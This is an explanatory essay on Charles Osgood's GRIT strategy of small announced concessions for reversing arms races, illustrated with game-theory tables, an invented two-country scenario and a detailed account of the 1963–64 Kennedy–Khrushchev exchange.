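# Graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT): small announced concessions as a way out of mutual escalation

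## Mutual escalation and Osgood's plan for reversing it

Graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT) is a strategy for getting two hostile parties out of a cycle of mutual threats. One party, the initiator, announces that it intends to lower tension, then makes a series of small concessions without waiting for an agreement. It invites the other party, the responder, to reciprocate, and if the responder does, the initiator makes larger concessions. The American psychologist Charles E. Osgood (1916–1991), of the University of Illinois, developed the plan between 1959 and 1962 with the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. Psychologists knew him mainly for his research on language and meaning, and he approached the Cold War as a problem of how people think at least as much as a problem of weapons.

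Osgood first published the plan in *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959), a long article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. He followed it with an 82-leaf monograph, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960), and a short book, *An alternative to war or surrender* (1962). He thought of the acronym GRIT while doodling at a conference in the early sixties. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), he wrote that he disliked acronyms in general but kept this one because it suggested the patience the method would need. Supporters of the plan most often cite President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in June 1963 as the case in which a government tried it.

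The plan raises the question, older than nuclear weapons, of whether a party can make small concessions without looking weak. It also raises the newer question of whether the same method would help AI agents (software systems that act on someone's behalf) that deal with each other repeatedly.

### How two sides that want calm keep escalating

In an escalation spiral, each side's defensive or retaliatory move provokes a stronger one from the other. For example, a country installs missiles because it fears an attack. Its neighbour sees the missiles but not the fear behind them, and orders more missiles of its own. The first country takes that order as proof that it was right to worry. The spiral can continue even if neither side wants a war or an advantage.

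Jerome Wiesner, an MIT electronics researcher who sat on the US President's Science Advisory Committee, described mutual escalation in nuclear weapons in his foreword to *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*. He had worked on American defence for years and had watched the Soviet Union match each advance, until both countries had weapons that neither could defend against. He wrote that each country was running an arms race with itself, because the other would soon have any new weapon it invented, and it would then have to defend against that weapon.

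Osgood looked to the psychology of language to explain why intelligent people on both sides would keep escalating. People produce sentences that join like with like ("Tom is tall and strong") much faster than sentences that join things that clash ("Tom is tall but weak"). He took this as a small sign of a general pressure toward consistency, which he called psycho-logic, and he thought the same pressure shapes how people see nations. If we are good and fair, they must be bad and unfair. People then find it acceptable for their own side to send troops to a friendly country on the enemy's border, but an outrage when the other side does the same. Stress makes this worse, in Osgood's view, because anxious people fall back on their most habitual responses, so officials become least able to think of a new course when they most need one.

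Osgood offers little evidence that findings about how quickly people finish sentences apply to how governments read troop movements, beyond mentioning studies of group decisions under stress. His remark about the double standard is more convincing as an observation about the Cold War than as a consequence of the sentence experiments. He made the same observation in 1961 to Tocsin, a student group at Harvard, saying that every move in the Cold War brought a matching military reaction and "a psychological mirror image", so that each camp kept confirming the other's picture of it. According to the Harvard Crimson's report, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, he also drew some hope from this, because governments that responded to each other so promptly might respond to friendly moves too. He pointed to the change of tone in both countries' editorials early that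 year, after a Soviet gesture concerning an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane and Kennedy's statement that U-2 spy flights had stopped.

Misreading explains why each side arms, but not fully why neither stops, since officials sometimes realize that the other side is frightened too. They could then ease off, but they worry that the other side will conclude that pressure works and press again for more. They are protecting their reputation for resolve, meaning others' belief that they will accept losses rather than give way. A government that cares enough about this reputation will refuse concessions it would otherwise be glad to make, and the other side will take the refusal as hostility.

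### The trap as a game

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have a standard model of this predicament called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or to defect. In an arms race, cooperating means holding back and defecting means building. The usual payoffs are these, with A's points first:

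| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting pays A more whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so two players who reason this way collect 1 point each when they could have had 3. (The numbers also make steady cooperation better than taking turns at exploiting each other, which yields an average of only 2.5.)

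A player in the table gets 5 for exploiting the other's trust and 0 for having its own trust exploited. The risk of getting 0 is enough to cause an escalation spiral. A government that has no wish to exploit its neighbour and would happily settle for 3 will still build if it expects the neighbour to build, because 1 is better than 0.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet many times, so each can reward or punish the other's last move. The best-known strategy for this game is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If both players use it, they will cooperate for as long as the game lasts.

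If the same two players both defect in one round, whether through a mistake, a misunderstanding or an old quarrel, each will copy the other's defection in every round that follows. Neither is greedy and both would prefer to cooperate, but they can't escape by copying each other. One of them has to cooperate without having been given a reason to. The next table shows twenty rounds in which A does so for one or two rounds before going back to tit for tat, while B plays tit for tat throughout.

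| | No one breaks the pattern | A cooperates once unprompted | A cooperates twice running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Round 2 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Round 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Total after 20 rounds | 20, 20 | 50, 50 | 57, 62 |

A single offer is not enough. B copies it one round late, by which time A has gone back to copying B's earlier defection, so the two keep taking turns cooperating and defecting. Two offers in a row lead to mutual cooperation. A loses one point in the first round and has made it up by the end of the second. This works only if B reciprocates. Against an opponent who always defects, A's two offers lose two points out of twenty, a small loss that would grow if A kept making offers.

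Osgood's plan looks much like the right-hand column. It also relies on the initiator being able to choose how much to risk on each step and to explain beforehand what it is doing, neither of which this game allows.

### An arms race in reverse

Osgood modelled the plan on escalation itself. A government that escalates deliberately hopes to push its opponent past the limit of the risk the opponent will bear before reaching its own limit. It acts unilaterally, and each step drives the opponent to respond with one of its own. The steps are graded in size, partly because logistics and technology allow nothing else. Osgood proposed to keep this pattern but reverse its direction, so that the steps would reduce tension and lead to a political settlement instead of a military one. In the 1962 book he called the result "an arms race in reverse", a phrase that the American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly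 quoted in 1987 with several of his rules. The political scientist Mulford Sibley made the underlying point in a passage that the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz used to open his 1965 essay *Unilateral Initiatives*. Sibley wrote that the arms race had grown out of a long series of unilateral acts, not a treaty, so the open question was whether unilateral acts could do as much for peace.

The symmetry between escalation and its reversal is attractive, but it is also the plan's weakest point. A government that ignores a threatening move may endanger its security, whereas it can safely ignore a friendly move, or accept the benefit and wait for the next one. The plan therefore needs something other than fear to bring about a response. In the abstract of *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961), Osgood relies on public opinion inside and outside the responding country, which would force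 an answer if the initiator kept up its steps for long enough. This assumes that the responding government is sensitive to such pressure, but one that controls its newspapers and cares little about foreign opinion would not feel much of it.

By 1961, both superpowers had been making friendly gestures for several years. Osgood thought that most had achieved nothing, for reasons that better planning could fix. Governments had made the gestures one at a time, with no policy behind them, and had used them as propaganda against each other. They had not announced them beforehand or made clear what response would be suitable.

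The 1959 article had already dealt with these faults by setting six conditions. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who credited Osgood as the first to express the idea, quoted them in full in the 1960 *Daedalus* issue. A step should put the side that makes it at a real but not crippling military disadvantage. The other side should clearly see the step as reducing the threat it faces. The step should not increase the threat to the initiator's heartland. The responder should be able to take a matching action, and the initiator should indicate what that action is. The initiator should announce the step in advance to allies, neutrals and enemies, presenting it as part of a consistent policy and stating the response it expects. Finally, the initiator should not make the step conditional on a promise to reciprocate.

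Fromm saw a difficulty in this list, pointing out in a note that any weakening of one power's capacity to attack adds to the other's. He concluded that the condition about the heartland could only be an ideal to aim for. His logic was right, and much of Osgood's later revision dealt with how much weakening an initiator could accept.

### The rules

Osgood set out the fullest form of the plan in 1983, with ten rules under three headings: keeping the initiator secure, inducing the other side to reciprocate, and showing that the steps are genuine.

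Osgood's first two rules protect the initiator's security. The initiator must not reduce its ability to inflict unacceptable nuclear retaliation if attacked with nuclear weapons (rule 1), and it must keep enough conventional force to respond proportionately to conventional aggression (rule 2). Osgood thought the retaliatory force allowed a country to take limited risks. He wanted it kept to the minimum that deters, and he wanted governments to say openly that it was meant for a second strike. With conventional forces, he cared much more about rough balance where the two armies faced each other than about the level at which they balanced. He advised starting in the calmest regions and working toward the tense ones.

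Under Rule 3, the initiator can take a bigger step next if the responder reciprocates in good faith and on a suitable scale; otherwise it continues with steps of about the same risk as before. Osgood called this the self-regulating feature of the plan. Under Rule 4, the initiator varies both the kind of step and where it takes place, so that it never gives away too much in any one field, such as submarines, or any one region, such as Europe. Osgood also thought that steady pushing in a single field could feel threatening to the responder and would narrow its choice of replies.

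The next group of rules concerns how the initiator presents its steps. It should signal a complete change of policy at the start and then make sure that everything it does fits the new policy (rule 5). Osgood rejected the idea, common among military planners of the time, that there was a best "mix" of threats and conciliation. He thought that people's reactions to threats and to promises are incompatible, and that each destroys the credibility of the other. He therefore wanted a campaign of conciliation to be controlled as tightly as a war. The initiator should publicly announce each step a reasonable time before carrying it out and identify it as part of the policy (rule 6). Psychologists later tested in the laboratory whether such announcements make a difference.

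Rule 6 also contains Osgood's main answer to the charge of weakness. The process must not begin with a large and sudden concession, because the opponent might read it as a loss of confidence and become more aggressive. Small early steps thus protect the initiator's reputation as well as its territory. *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) describes a proper step as large enough for the other side to notice and small enough not to endanger the initiator. Bunn's earlier piece for the Belfer Center, *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), also called for the step to be reversible, and indisputable enough to convince the adversary of a real change. These requirements conflict, because a dishonest government could fake a step that it can reverse with little loss.

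Each announcement should explicitly invite the opponent to reciprocate in some form (rule 7), without specifying exactly what the initiator wants. Osgood argued that an exact request sounds like a demand, which implies punishment for refusing. Bunn adds that a frightened opponent will probably think any specific request asks too much. The response can be quite different in kind, as long as it has the same intent. Osgood believed that reciprocating voluntarily would soften an opponent's attitude more than anything else.

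The last three rules are about proving the initiator's intentions. The initiator must carry out the steps it has announced on schedule, whether or not the other side has committed to anything (rule 8). It must also keep taking steps for a considerable period even if the other side doesn't respond (rule 9). Osgood admitted that this rule "raises the hackles of most military men", and he compared the effect of the repeated steps to the steady pounding of a nail. The steps must be as unambiguous and easy to verify as possible (rule 10), particularly early on, when the risks are small and suspicion is high.

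An opponent may well do something threatening while the initiator is still making concessions. According to Bunn, Osgood called for a "measured response", strong enough to show that the new policy is not a sign of weakness but restrained enough to leave the way open. This seems to conflict with the claim that threats and promises cannot be mixed, but the two are compatible if the initiator answers the hostile act where it happened and on about the same scale, while continuing its announced concessions everywhere else. The 1962 rules suggest this approach, since the initiator is to persevere regardless of "events of a tension-increasing nature elsewhere". But the responder will see the measured response and the concessions coming from the same government in the same month, and Osgood's own psychology suggests that it will pay more attention to the measured response.

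### How the emphasis moved toward protecting the initiator

Osgood revised the list over time. Bidgood, an arms-control specialist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, observes that a version Osgood published in 1980 has ten criteria and puts much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side takes advantage. Comparing the six conditions of 1959 with the ten rules of 1983 supports this. Osgood's first condition in 1959 was that a step should clearly disadvantage the side making it, "yet not cripplingly so." The first two rules of 1983 instead state what the initiator must never give up, two more limit its risk, and none requires a step to disadvantage the initiator. That disadvantage had been part of the proof of sincerity, which in the later list comes from punctual execution, persistence and verification.

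In 1959 the plan was for the initiator to announce the response it expected, but by the 1962 book the initiator was to invite a response "in some form". The 1962 rules also required that the opponent be unable to predict the field, place and time of a step before the announcement. None of the ten rules of 1983 repeats this requirement, perhaps because surprise fits poorly with a campaign meant to reassure.

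Every revision of GRIT left one weakness in place. Rule 3 lets the stakes rise as each side responds to the other, and Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar Bidgood cites, objects that nothing in GRIT ensures that a party which behaved well over small matters will behave well over large ones. The temptation to cheat grows with each round. Osgood could reply that the initiator keeps its retaliatory force throughout, so it would lose only one step if betrayed. That reply is strong early on, when a step might be a cultural exchange, but weakens as the steps get bigger.

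### What GRIT is not

Critics often mistook the plan for a call for unilateral disarmament, and the title of Osgood's 1960 article, "A Case for Graduated Unilateral Disarmament", encouraged this reading. Horowitz distinguishes unilateral disarmament from a unilateral initiative. In unilateral disarmament, one side quickly dismantles its military, or at least its nuclear arsenal, whatever the other side does, though advocates expect the other side to follow. A unilateral initiative is a limited step, small enough to leave room for the other side to do likewise. Fromm believed that complete disarmament by one side was less dangerous than a continued arms race, but he put forward Osgood's graduated version as the practical proposal because he thought neither Washington nor Moscow would accept the complete one.

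The comparison with appeasement is more damaging. A government appeases when it meets an opponent's demand in the hope that this will satisfy the opponent. Under GRIT, the initiator does not give in to a demand. It chooses the field, size and date of each concession, keeps its means of retaliation, and makes larger concessions only when the opponent reciprocates. But the opponent may not see these differences, because they exist in the initiator's plans. Game theorists and political scientists have since studied formally whether an opponent can tell the two kinds of concession apart.

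Under GRIT, one side makes a concession without first securing one in return. Fromm described the normal method of negotiation as one in which each concession depends on "a corresponding and guaranteed concession" from the other side, and he blamed mutual suspicion for the resulting deadlock. Osgood, whose book the Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, thought his plan "more like courtship than marriage", with each side watching the other and sometimes leading, sometimes following. He meant the steps to create conditions in which negotiators could make progress, not to replace treaties.

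Tit for tat is more similar to GRIT, since it also rewards cooperation and answers hostility. But in mutual defection, a tit-for-tat player waits for the other side to cooperate first, while a GRIT initiator makes the first concession and continues after a refusal. The GRIT initiator also retaliates only as much as it must, instead of matching every defection in full.

Horowitz had a more basic doubt, which applies to all unilateral initiatives. Their advocates ask officials to respond reasonably to reasonable acts, and he saw little evidence that governments under stress do so, especially when the rewards are low. He added that the Cold War served real interests. Arms workers, for instance, might fear a peace initiative more than the missiles. Osgood's diagnosis strengthens the first objection, because he too held that officials under stress have a distorted view of the enemy. His remedy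 was to repeat the message through actions until it became hard to misread. That could correct a misperception, but it would not remove an arms manufacturer's financial interest in the Cold War.

### Six moves between two invented countries

Arden and Brask are neighbours with a long quarrel. Each has 40 artillery batteries near the border and jams the other's radio. Arden's generals think they need 30 batteries to hold the line. Arden decides to try GRIT.

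| Move | Side | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arden | Declares a new policy of lowering tension, announces that it will stop jamming Brask's radio on 1 March, and invites Brask to respond as it sees fit. The jamming stops on 1 March. Brask does nothing. |
| 2 | Arden | Announces that it will free twelve Brask fishermen on 1 April, and frees them. |
| 3 | Brask | Reopens a railway crossing that it closed the year before. |
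| 4 | Arden | Gives notice and then pulls four batteries back from the quietest part of the border. It also promises to admit Brask observers to its army exercise on 1 August. |
| 5 | Brask | Seizes an Arden survey ship in a disputed strait. |
| 6 | Arden | Sends armed escorts with its other survey ships and demands the return of the seized one. It leaves the four batteries where they are and admits the observers on 1 August. |

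Arden's opposition will attack the second move because it seems to reward silence. After Brask's inaction, Arden takes another step of about the same risk in a different field. Under tit for tat it would have switched the jammers back on, and the year would have gone like the one before. Brask's reply, a railway crossing, is nothing like the release of prisoners, and negotiators could have spent months on how many fishermen a crossing is worth. For Osgood it is enough that the crossing lowers tension, so Arden's fourth move can be larger. It gives up four batteries and leaves 36, still more than the generals need.

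Some people in Arden will say that the concessions invited the seizure of the ship, and they may be right. Arden cannot tell from one incident whether Brask's government is testing for weakness or a naval captain acted without orders. Its sixth move suits either case fairly well. The escorts make a second seizure more dangerous for Brask, and the observers still arrive on the promised date, so nobody in Brask can say that Arden broke its promise at the first quarrel. If Brask had instead moved guns into the stretch of border that Arden had thinned out, a measured response would have been to bring the four batteries back, because their withdrawal would have given Brask the opening.

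Arden's next moves should be no bigger than its fourth until Brask answers again, and should if possible involve something other than artillery. If Arden withdrew two batteries every month and got nothing in return, it would use up its whole margin of ten in five months, although no single step had looked dangerous. Osgood's rules about variety and retained strength are meant to prevent this. They do not specify when Arden should give up if Brask never answers. Osgood said only that the steps should continue over "a considerable period".

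## The Kennedy–Khrushchev exchange of 1963

In the case that made Osgood's plan famous, the Soviet Union responded too quickly to show how long an initiator should continue without an answer. President Kennedy spoke at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. Within nine days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had praised the speech in Pravda, and his government had stopped jamming the Voice of America, the US government's foreign radio service. Within two months the two countries had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Much of what followed the speech had begun before it, so the dates support a more modest claim than that of GRIT's supporters, who treat these months as proof that it works.

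### What was already under way

The two governments had argued for years about a ban on nuclear tests, and underground tests were the obstacle. Instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, which the Soviet government regarded as licensed spying. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), an MIT study for the US government's arms-control agency, traced the Soviet position almost month by month. In late August and early September 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet delegate in Geneva offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with an uninspected moratorium on underground tests while talks went on. The Western delegates refused because they would not accept another unpoliced moratorium after the Soviet Union had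 resumed testing in 1961.

On 19 December 1962, two months after the crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy and accepted two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. He made clear that he was doing so mainly to help Kennedy win support for a treaty at home. Kennedy replied cordially that he needed at least eight to ten. The Western governments lowered their demand to seven on 1 April 1963, but by the end of that month the Soviet negotiator was calling the debate "a sheer waste of time."

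This letter complicates the usual story, in which Kennedy acts first. Seen from Moscow, Khrushchev had made a concession six months before the speech, and Kennedy had responded by asking for about three times as much. Khrushchev made the offer inside a private negotiation, and it would have taken effect only with a treaty, so it was not a conciliatory step in Osgood's sense. But it went unrewarded. According to a declassified history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA, 2025, online edition), the Soviet Union withdrew the offer after the limited treaty was signed and argued that each country's own seismic instruments were enough.

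Private contacts were going better than the public debate. In March 1963 scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain met in London, evidently with their governments' approval, and convinced each other that all three countries wanted a treaty. According to the document list in the State Department's *April 1963*, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, exchanged drafts of letters to Khrushchev in mid-April. They wrote to him on 24 April and again on 31 May, and his second reply cleared the way for high-level talks in Moscow. On 5 April the Soviet delegate in Geneva had also accepted an American proposal for a hot line between the two capitals. The Soviet government had therefore agreed to the hot line in principle and to new talks on testing before Kennedy gave his speech.

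### The speech and its sequel

In *American University Commencement*, Kennedy (1963) described the arms race much as Osgood had, as a "vicious and dangerous cycle" in which suspicion bred suspicion and weapons bred counter-weapons. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, reminded them that at least 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War, and warned them against treating communication as an exchange of threats. He conceded nothing on the substance of the dispute, calling the Communist drive to impose its system on others the main cause of world tension and saying that the American commitment to West Berlin was undiminished.

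Kennedy then announced that talks on a comprehensive test ban would soon begin in Moscow, and that the United States would not conduct nuclear tests in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so." He added that the country would not be the first to resume testing.

Kennedy's pledge covered only nuclear tests in the atmosphere and depended on other countries' restraint. Later accounts make it broader. Bunn writes that the United States would stop testing its nuclear weapons until the powers could reach a treaty, and supporters often speak of a halt. But neither side was testing in the atmosphere at the time, which is why Kennedy promised not to be the first to "resume". He gave up the option of testing there but did not restrict underground tests.

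The table lists the main steps from the speech to the following spring. A "unilateral" step is one that a government took without the other's agreement. In a "consulted" step, the two governments sounded each other out and then acted separately, and in a "negotiated" step they settled terms together. Most of the dates come from Clemens and Griffiths.

| Date | Step | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
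| 10 June 1963 | Kennedy pledges not to be first to resume atmospheric tests | Unilateral, on condition that others refrain |
| 10 June | Kennedy announces the Moscow talks | Negotiated in private letters since April |
| 15 June | Khrushchev praises the speech in Pravda | Unilateral |
| 19 June | Soviet jamming of the Voice of America ends | Unilateral |
| 20 June | The two governments sign the hot line agreement | Negotiated |
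| 2 July | Khrushchev offers a ban that leaves out underground tests | Unilateral change of position, with a condition attached |
| 5 August | Ministers sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty | Negotiated |
| October | Kennedy approves the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union | Negotiated trade |
| 17 October | The UN General Assembly calls on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit | Negotiated, after a Soviet offer on 19 September |
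| 13 December | Khrushchev announces a cut in the Soviet military budget, and Washington announces one too | Unilateral in form, consulted according to Bunn |
| 20 April 1964 | Washington, Moscow and London announce cuts in material for nuclear weapons | Consulted |

Before the treaty was signed, Kennedy took one unnegotiated step and Khrushchev took three. Under Osgood's strategy, the initiator would have taken a series of such steps.

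Sources disagree about when the Soviets stopped jamming Western broadcasts. Bunn says that they turned off their jammers so that their citizens could hear Kennedy's speech, and that Pravda and Izvestia printed the full text. Kissinger, as national security adviser, told President Nixon in a memorandum that the jamming had "ceased abruptly on June 19, 1963," nine days after the speech. Lipien, writing for the Cold War Radio Museum, quotes the same date from a book by the former Lithuanian minister Rimantas Pleikys, who says that jamming of the BBC and Deutsche Welle also stopped and thinks the Soviet motive was propaganda. Clemens and Griffiths put the change in "May and June," which would mean that it started before the speech. The Soviets may have let the speech through on the day and ended the jamming generally nine days later, but the sources don't settle it.

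Whenever exactly it began, the end of jamming is the best example of reciprocation in the sequence. Kennedy had mentioned in the speech that Americans did not need to jam foreign broadcasts, but he had not asked for anything. The Soviet response was different in kind from his pledge. It gave up some government control over what Soviet citizens heard, and it lasted five years, until the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. The change had limits, though. According to the summary of the Wilson Center's *Soviet Ambassador Dorynin on Radio Liberty* (1963), the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, denounced Radio Liberty, an American-backed station, as subversive in October.

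The plan for a hot line predates the speech. The Soviet delegate had accepted it in April, and Kennedy himself referred to it as a proposal already on the table. Clinton St. Quarterly and Bunn both count it among the speech's quick results because the two sides signed within about ten days. Clinton St. Quarterly also says Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days after the speech, which would be 15 June, the day of his comments in Pravda. Clemens and Griffiths list the friendly Soviet signals of that month but do not mention a bomber halt, so it is safer not to count it.

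The treaty is a harder case, because the talks were arranged before the speech but Khrushchev changed his position after it. In Berlin on 2 July he dropped his demand for a moratorium on underground tests, which had caused his offer of the previous September to fail. He also asked for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances to go with the treaty. By 19 July he was only hoping for one, and his negotiators put little emphasis on it after the first day of the Moscow talks. The negotiators settled the remaining differences, over the right to withdraw and which governments would hold the signed copies, with little trouble and initialed the text on 25 July. According to ACDA's history, they left out underground tests because they could make no further progress on inspections.

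The day after the initialing, Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that the June speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt." The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records this remark and adds that he hoped Kennedy would consolidate his position on the basis of the speech. The Soviet press's later behavior carries more weight than praise given to a negotiator just after a success. The United States resumed underground testing almost immediately after signing the treaty. J. D. Bernal, president of the World Peace Council, condemned the tests as an affront to humanity, and Moscow carried his statement on 4 September. Clemens and Griffiths understood that Soviet news agencies were then ordered not to publish or broadcast it, and they found no Soviet criticism of the tests until 12 October. A few months earlier, Soviet media had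 attacked an American test resumption as an attempt to poison the Geneva talks.

The Soviet side moved first on weapons in orbit, although its delegate had rejected a Mexican draft treaty on the subject in June. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered an agreement on 19 September, Kennedy accepted talks the next day, and a month later the General Assembly adopted a resolution by acclamation. The resolution only called on states to refrain from putting such weapons in orbit. Bunn calls this agreement on the Outer Space Treaty, but that treaty came in 1967. Moscow radio had first reported an "agreement in principle" among three governments. When this became an expression of intention by two of them, Soviet commentators praised the result without mentioning the change.

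The wheat sale is the weakest example of GRIT in the exchange. The Soviet Union wanted grain after a poor harvest and American farmers had a surplus to sell, so both sides gained at once, and the trade can be explained without a theory of tension reduction. Selling to the enemy was still politically awkward, and the Miller Center lists White House recordings of meetings on the sale on 30 September and 1 October, so Kennedy's advisers clearly saw it as a matter of national security.

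### Etzioni's reading, and the autumn

In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1970, first published in 1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a test of the psychological account of the arms race. If mutual suspicion drives the race, gestures that lower it should be returned and make real negotiation possible, even when they change the military balance very little. On his reading, this is roughly what happened between June and the autumn. The steps' small military value is no objection to this reading, since they were meant to change the mood.

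The small concessions are also consistent with neither government intending to change course. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, neither party yielded anything that would close off a future option. Both could have made the same gestures, enjoyed the praise and continued building missiles. Larger concessions that required sacrifice would have helped show whether they intended to change course, but the exchange faltered at that point.

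Etzioni thought the trial had succeeded too well for the Americans running it. He gave three reasons for the pause that autumn: the administration believed hopes in the West were getting out of hand, allies (above all West Germany) were objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. He also described a danger Washington had apparently not foreseen. The Russians answered American initiatives and then offered some of their own, so the United States had to either reciprocate or let the new mood weaken, and "it could lose control of the experiment."

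The Soviet record supports part of this. In July Khrushchev proposed the non-aggression pact, frozen or reduced military budgets, measures against surprise attack, and both fewer foreign troops and an exchange of military representatives in the two Germanies. According to Moscow, which had an interest in showing a divided NATO, France, West Germany, Greece and Turkey opposed even talks about the pact at a meeting in Paris in late August. Such resistance is hard for an initiator to handle because GRIT is a plan for two parties, and a concession that reassures the opponent may alarm an ally that depends on the initiator's protection.

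Others besides the United States contributed to the pause. On 11 October, NATO governments began talks on a Multilateral Force, a planned nuclear fleet in which West Germany would take part. On 21 October the Soviet news agency TASS issued the first major warning to the West since the treaty, saying that the force could block further agreements. On 25 October Khrushchev warned against letting détente make supporters of disarmament less active. Kennedy was assassinated on 22 November. Clemens and Griffiths attribute the colder Soviet tone to Khrushchev's continuing trouble with the Chinese and to the small chance of new agreements after Kennedy's death.

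A lack of further offers does not fully explain the slowdown. Kennedy's government kept pursuing the Multilateral Force, a NATO plan that predated the speech, while professing a new policy. Soviet leaders were bound to wonder which reflected the real American intention. Osgood had warned about this conflict between threats and conciliation, and it appeared about four months into the first serious trial of GRIT.

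### The exchange under Johnson

Matthew Bunn argues in a piece for the Belfer Center that Etzioni ended the story too early, because further reciprocal steps followed in the Johnson administration. He points to a law-review article discussing some of them by his father, George Bunn, the first general counsel of the US arms-control agency. Bunn and Rhinelander (1997), in *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control*, list announcements by both governments about military budgets and fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium used in weapons), and secret withdrawals of some troops from East and West Germany. They class these as reciprocal unilateral measures, because nobody signed an agreement or submitted one to a legislature.

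The announcements of April 1964 are the best documented of these steps, and they took considerable preparation. Johnson and Khrushchev were exchanging private messages on arms control by 2 March, when Dobrynin delivered one from Khrushchev, according to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. On 9 March Johnson proposed a joint announcement of cuts. The slow Soviet reply worried his advisers, including Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, who had recommended the American cut in February. Messages from the two leaders crossed on 17 April. On 20 April both governments made their announcements, and the British government joined them.

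According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the announcements, the United States would produce 20 percent less plutonium and 40 percent less enriched uranium over four years, counting earlier reductions. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev promised to stop building two large new plutonium reactors but gave no figure for uranium, saying he would set the amount by looking at NATO's total production. He told Johnson that this was "not a disarmament measure." He valued it as a case of what he called mutual example, and he suggested extending the method to troops in Germany. If the United States went beyond a withdrawal of 7,500 men and reduced its permanent garrison, he would reduce his, provided that the West German army did not grow to fill the gap.

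Bunn is right that the exchange outlived Kennedy, and this matters for judging Etzioni's explanation of the pause. If Washington had simply lost its nerve because it was being asked for too much, it is odd that a new president announced large cuts in the production of bomb material six months later, in an election year. But the method had changed. In June 1963 Kennedy spoke first, at a small risk that Khrushchev would ignore him. In April 1964 each leader knew what the other would announce, and roughly when, before committing himself. Consulting in advance removes most of the danger of being exploited, but also most of the evidence of good faith that Osgood expected a lone step to supply.

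Publicly, relations had meanwhile worsened again. In the Geneva session that opened in January 1964, Soviet negotiators rejected American proposals for a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers, and by 1 March Gromyko was blaming the West for the lack of progress. After the April announcements, the two sides made no further arms-control agreement, formal or informal, before Khrushchev's colleagues removed him that October.

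### Did Kennedy follow Osgood?

Bunn writes in the Belfer Center piece that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's 1962 book, but cites no document to support this. A copy of the book among Kennedy's papers would show that someone had sent it to the White House, but not that Kennedy had read it or acted on it. The speech does resemble Osgood's writing, but only in general ways. By 1963 many people thought that suspicion fueled the arms race, and Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had said something similar three years earlier.

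The testimony against direct influence is stronger, though it too is second hand. Clinton St. Quarterly reported in 1987 that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had not heard of GRIT until recently, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bundy could have forgotten, or Kennedy could have read something that his adviser hadn't. Bundy's account of Kennedy's plans is stronger evidence, because GRIT calls for a graduated series of steps, not just a friendly speech. Kennedy had also made similar gestures before the book was published. In a speech at Harvard in October 1961, Osgood praised Kennedy's statement that the U-2 flights had stopped.

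A government may still have followed the method without knowing its name. The next table compares the American side of the exchange with Osgood's ten rules of 1983.

| Osgood's rule | American conduct, June 1963 to April 1964 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the means of nuclear retaliation | The pledge and the treaty left the arsenal alone | Followed |
| 2. Keep enough conventional force | Small troop withdrawals only | Followed |
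| 3. Enlarge the steps if the other side answers | No larger American step of its own came after June | Mostly not |
| 4. Vary the kind and place of the steps | Tests, wheat, budgets, bomb material, troops | Followed, by accident or design |
| 5. Declare a new policy and make all conduct fit it | Clear declaration, then the Multilateral Force | Half followed |
| 6. Announce each step publicly beforehand | The pledge was public, but the troop withdrawals were secret | Half followed |
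| 7. Invite an answer without specifying it | The pledge called for like restraint in testing | Half followed |
| 8. Carry out steps on schedule without a promise in return | The pledge held, but its condition was part of it | Half followed |
| 9. Persist without an answer | Moscow answered within days | Not tested |
| 10. Make the steps easy to verify | Yes for atmospheric tests, no for budgets and bomb material | Half followed |

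The score depends somewhat on how strictly one reads each rule, but the exchange was weakest on the rules that matter most to the theory. Any cautious government would follow the first two rules without having heard of Osgood. The distinctive rules are 3 and 9, which turn one gesture into a campaign. Kennedy's government did not get far enough with rule 3 and had no occasion to apply rule 9. Military men disliked rule 9 the most, and the 1963 exchange provides no evidence on whether they were right.

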